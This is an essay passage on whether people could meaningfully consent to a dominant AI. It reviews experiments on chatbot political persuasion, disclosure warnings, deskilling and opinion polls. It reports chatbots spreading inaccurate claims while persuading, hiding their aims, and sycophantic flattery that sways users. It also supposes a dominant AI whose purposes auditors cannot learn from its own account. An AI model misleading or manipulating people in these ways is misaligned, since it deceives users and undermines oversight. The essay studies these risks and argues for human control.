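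The strongest argument against an absolute rule that humans must keep control is that the results might be worse than under an AI. Humans have started terrible wars and come close to starting a nuclear one. A sufficiently wise system might prevent the next war, in which case keeping control could lead to millions of deaths. But people would have to know that the system was wise before they accepted it, and they would be relying on that judgement permanently. A system that only advised them could offer much of the benefit while still letting them correct a mistake.

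Altman and Brockman's limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin notes that they did not propose a first limit or say who would check that developers obeyed and what would happen to one that did not. Altman and Brockman would let developers pass each threshold after showing that they had enough safeguards. Unless somebody else judged the safeguards, a company that profits from passing the threshold would decide for everyone whether that was safe. Burnham at least named elected governments as the proper authority, although no single government can bind developers in other countries.

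Both statements also deal mainly with how capable AI systems become and whether people can control them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual systems do what their designers intend would not prevent gradual disempowerment. A government that collected its taxes from the owners of AI systems might have less and less reason to listen to anyone else, even if every system in the country obeyed its owner and shut down on request.

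## Experiments and surveys on human judgement about AI

Nobody has seriously asked people whether they would accept a dominant AI, and no experiment could reproduce the choice. Researchers have studied narrower, related questions. Political conversations with chatbots roughly approximate the influence a powerful system might have over people deciding whether to accept it. Doctors who lose an AI tool they have grown used to are a small-scale example of withdrawing from dependence. Surveys record what people expect from AI and what they want governments to do about it.

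### Political persuasion by chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, and a version of it appeared in *Science* that December. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues in total. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

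Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared chatbots would use to persuade, added less than half a point in these experiments. Telling the model to use facts and evidence made more difference. Opinion moved by 10.6 points with that instruction, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

The facts were often wrong, however. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims with another AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate overall, but when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models and methods.

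| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Shift among people who began opposed (points) | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims (%) | 16.0 | 29.7 |

On these figures, a person heard roughly one false claim in an average conversation and six or seven in the most persuasive kind. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. A developer who trained a system only to persuade might therefore end up with one that misled people, without intending to.

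A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not detectably improve the debaters.

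Most of the AI models' advantage came from speed. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The people they tried to persuade were also poor judges of accuracy, since those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

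In a fourth experiment, people who talked with an AI model about Save the Children gave the charity about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. A donation is a little closer to consent than an opinion rating is, because the donor gives something up.

These participants were mostly British, and all of them were paid. Few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a machine that disagreed with them. In a separate study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her, while opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved closer to 10. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump years earlier. Few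 people have a settled view on whether an AI system should verify arms treaties, so their opinions on that might be easier to change.

### Disclosure and warnings

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) came close to testing whether influence would still work if people knew about it, which is the disclosure test from the Italian election of 1948. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its aim. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions.

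| What participants saw | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| An AI label | 13.1 |
| An AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI anyway. Revealing the purpose halved the chatbot's influence, at least on these sixty issues, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose because chatbots had already proved persuasive on them.

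The other half would pass the disclosure test, which may mean the test is too lenient. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her can still believe a false statistic. Disclosure addresses hidden motives, but somebody else has to check the facts.

A simpler warning may work as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48 per cent (the true figure is probably between 37 and 60). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. Their general trust in AI did not fall measurably.

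Warnings worked less well against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested them on chatbots that tell users what they want to hear when giving personal advice. Detailed warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how likely it was to sway them. This is the more worrying result if people rely on AI companions. A debating chatbot is obviously an opponent, and a warning gives people a reason to argue back, but they may not want to argue with a chatbot that agrees with them.

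In these experiments, the researchers wrote the warnings, and the warnings were true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that outside an experiment, a disclosure depends on what the operator reports, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If the operator were a dominant AI, auditors would need a way to learn its purposes without relying on its own account of them.

### How long the persuasion lasts

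In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

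Other effects faded faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who talked with a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think felt warmer towards Republicans, but only about a fifth of the effect remained a week later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found no lasting effect on its main measures.

A single conversation therefore matters much more the day before a referendum than the year before. But people would talk with a dominant AI repeatedly. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone 12 points, 40 per cent of any shift survives until the next month, and the effects add up. The total shift is 16.8 points after the second conversation and approaches 20 as the conversations continue. By then, even just before each new conversation, the person would be about 8 points from where she started.

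The assumption that the effects add up is probably too strong, since people who have already been persuaded have less room to move. Nobody has run such an experiment for a year, let alone for the decades over which Hume thought subjects grew used to their kings. Because the effects fade, governments could hold two votes several months apart and require both to pass. This would filter out some of the enthusiasm produced by a short campaign, but only if the campaign stopped between the votes.

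### Skill loss after working with AI

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting such growths. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool, some in the three months before it arrived and the rest in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before the tool's arrival to 22.4 per cent after.

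That is a fall of about a fifth, with a margin of error from 6 to 37 per cent of the original rate. If the fall reflected only a loss of skill, it would be faster than the 15 per cent a year in the invented example of people losing the power to withdraw.

It probably measured other things too. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for everything. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even when doctors used the AI tool in the second period, their adenoma detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate without the tool a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the tool could not make up for it, or something else had changed.

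The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the tool, according to Fortune (2025). By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a reassuring signal that doctors keep learning when they use such tools. The Polish result is a reason to run a randomised trial, but not a reliable estimate of how fast skills decline.

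The study might also understate how much skill people would lose after handing power to an AI, because the Polish doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient themselves. Engineers who had left an electricity grid to an AI system for ten years would have stopped doing the work altogether. The study ended after three months, so it provides no evidence on whether the doctors' skills recovered, which matters just as much for the power to withdraw.

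In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automatic systems. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even though they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but if the pattern is general, people who rely on an AI system might keep their routine skills and lose the judgement they need to tell whether the system is working. Most safeguards on a dominant AI would depend on that judgement.

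People who start work after a handover may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. This modestly supports the idea that a society could use a powerful AI system and stay able to do without it, if people designed the system for that purpose and accepted slower work.

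### What people expect from AI and what they want

For consent to be informed, people who agree to live with powerful AI systems should expect roughly what they will get. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations.

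| | US adults (%) | Anthropic staff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39 | 91 |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030 | 5 (of workers) | Over half |

The staff may be wrong. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to join an AI company, and staff have a financial interest in its success. But they also see models before the public does, and most forecasters in recent years have expected too little progress. Whichever group is right, the public and the companies would understand an agreement differently. If the staff are right, most Americans voting on powerful AI today would misjudge what they were agreeing to, and if the public is right, the companies would be describing something they could not deliver.

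Americans are clearer about what they want. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with little difference between the parties. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that almost the same share, 63 per cent, thought AI was moving too fast in a survey that February.

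People can easily agree that human control should be a priority when the question involves no trade-off. Quinnipiac University included one in a poll the same month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Offered four options for AI companies, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Only 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders.

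In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may overstate the result, because the question asked only how concerned people were, and someone might answer "somewhat concerned" about almost any catastrophe a pollster mentioned. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a safer guide. When Quinnipiac asked what worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

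Roser's wider comparison is more reliable. In all five surveys it covers, which used random samples and differently worded questions, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. Wording still affected the answers considerably, since 37 per cent of people chose a middle answer when Pew offered one.

Many Americans also seem to have noticed the danger of dependence. In a survey of nearly 52,000 of them in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 56 per cent feared cognitive dependency on AI. Only job losses worried more of them, at 64 per cent. A dominant AI would affect people in other countries just as much, and their opinions may differ. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research, cautions against generalising its findings to other parts of the world.

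### Why polls and assemblies are not consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The second condition is unusual because, without public support, the ban would stay in place even if every expert thought the technology was safe.

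The statement did not specify how to measure public buy-in, whose opinion would count or how large a majority would be needed. If a favourable poll were enough, developers would have a strong reason to produce one. Their chatbots might help, since a single conversation can move opinion by ten points for long enough to affect a survey taken the next day.

Even an honest poll would not be consent. Suppose 90 per cent of patients with a certain illness tell a researcher they would want an operation. A surgeon still has to ask each patient before operating, including those who took part in the survey, because they were describing a preference and nobody told them that their answer would authorise anything. The 2,140 people in the AP-NORC poll were a good sample of public opinion, but nobody had chosen them as representatives, so they also had no authority to speak for the other 260 million or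 so American adults.

Citizens' assemblies address some of these problems. Organisers pick members by lot, give them time with experts and ask them to agree on recommendations, so the members understand the question much better than people who answer a telephone poll. In 2024 Belgium convened about sixty residents to discuss AI and European policy. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Both groups mainly discussed existing uses of AI, and neither had to decide whether humans should give up control to a more capable system.

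An assembly on that question would be valuable, but its members would not have the authority to accept a dominant AI on everyone's behalf. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has also pointed out that deliberation makes members less like the public they came from. If they begin by opposing a dominant AI and change their minds because of what they learn, the rest of the public, who have not learned the same things, still oppose it. Letting the assembly decide would require the public to defer to it blindly.

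Ireland avoided this problem when it changed its abortion law. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, and in May 2018 voters approved the change by 66 per cent to 34. The assembly informed the debate before the referendum authorised the change. A vote on a dominant AI could follow the same steps, but the Irish could hold another referendum if they changed their minds, and people who had accepted a dominant AI might not be able to.

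Polls are more useful for showing that consent is missing than for showing that it exists. If a government or a company announced that Americans had agreed to live under an AI system they could not overrule, there would be good reason not to believe it, because eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control.
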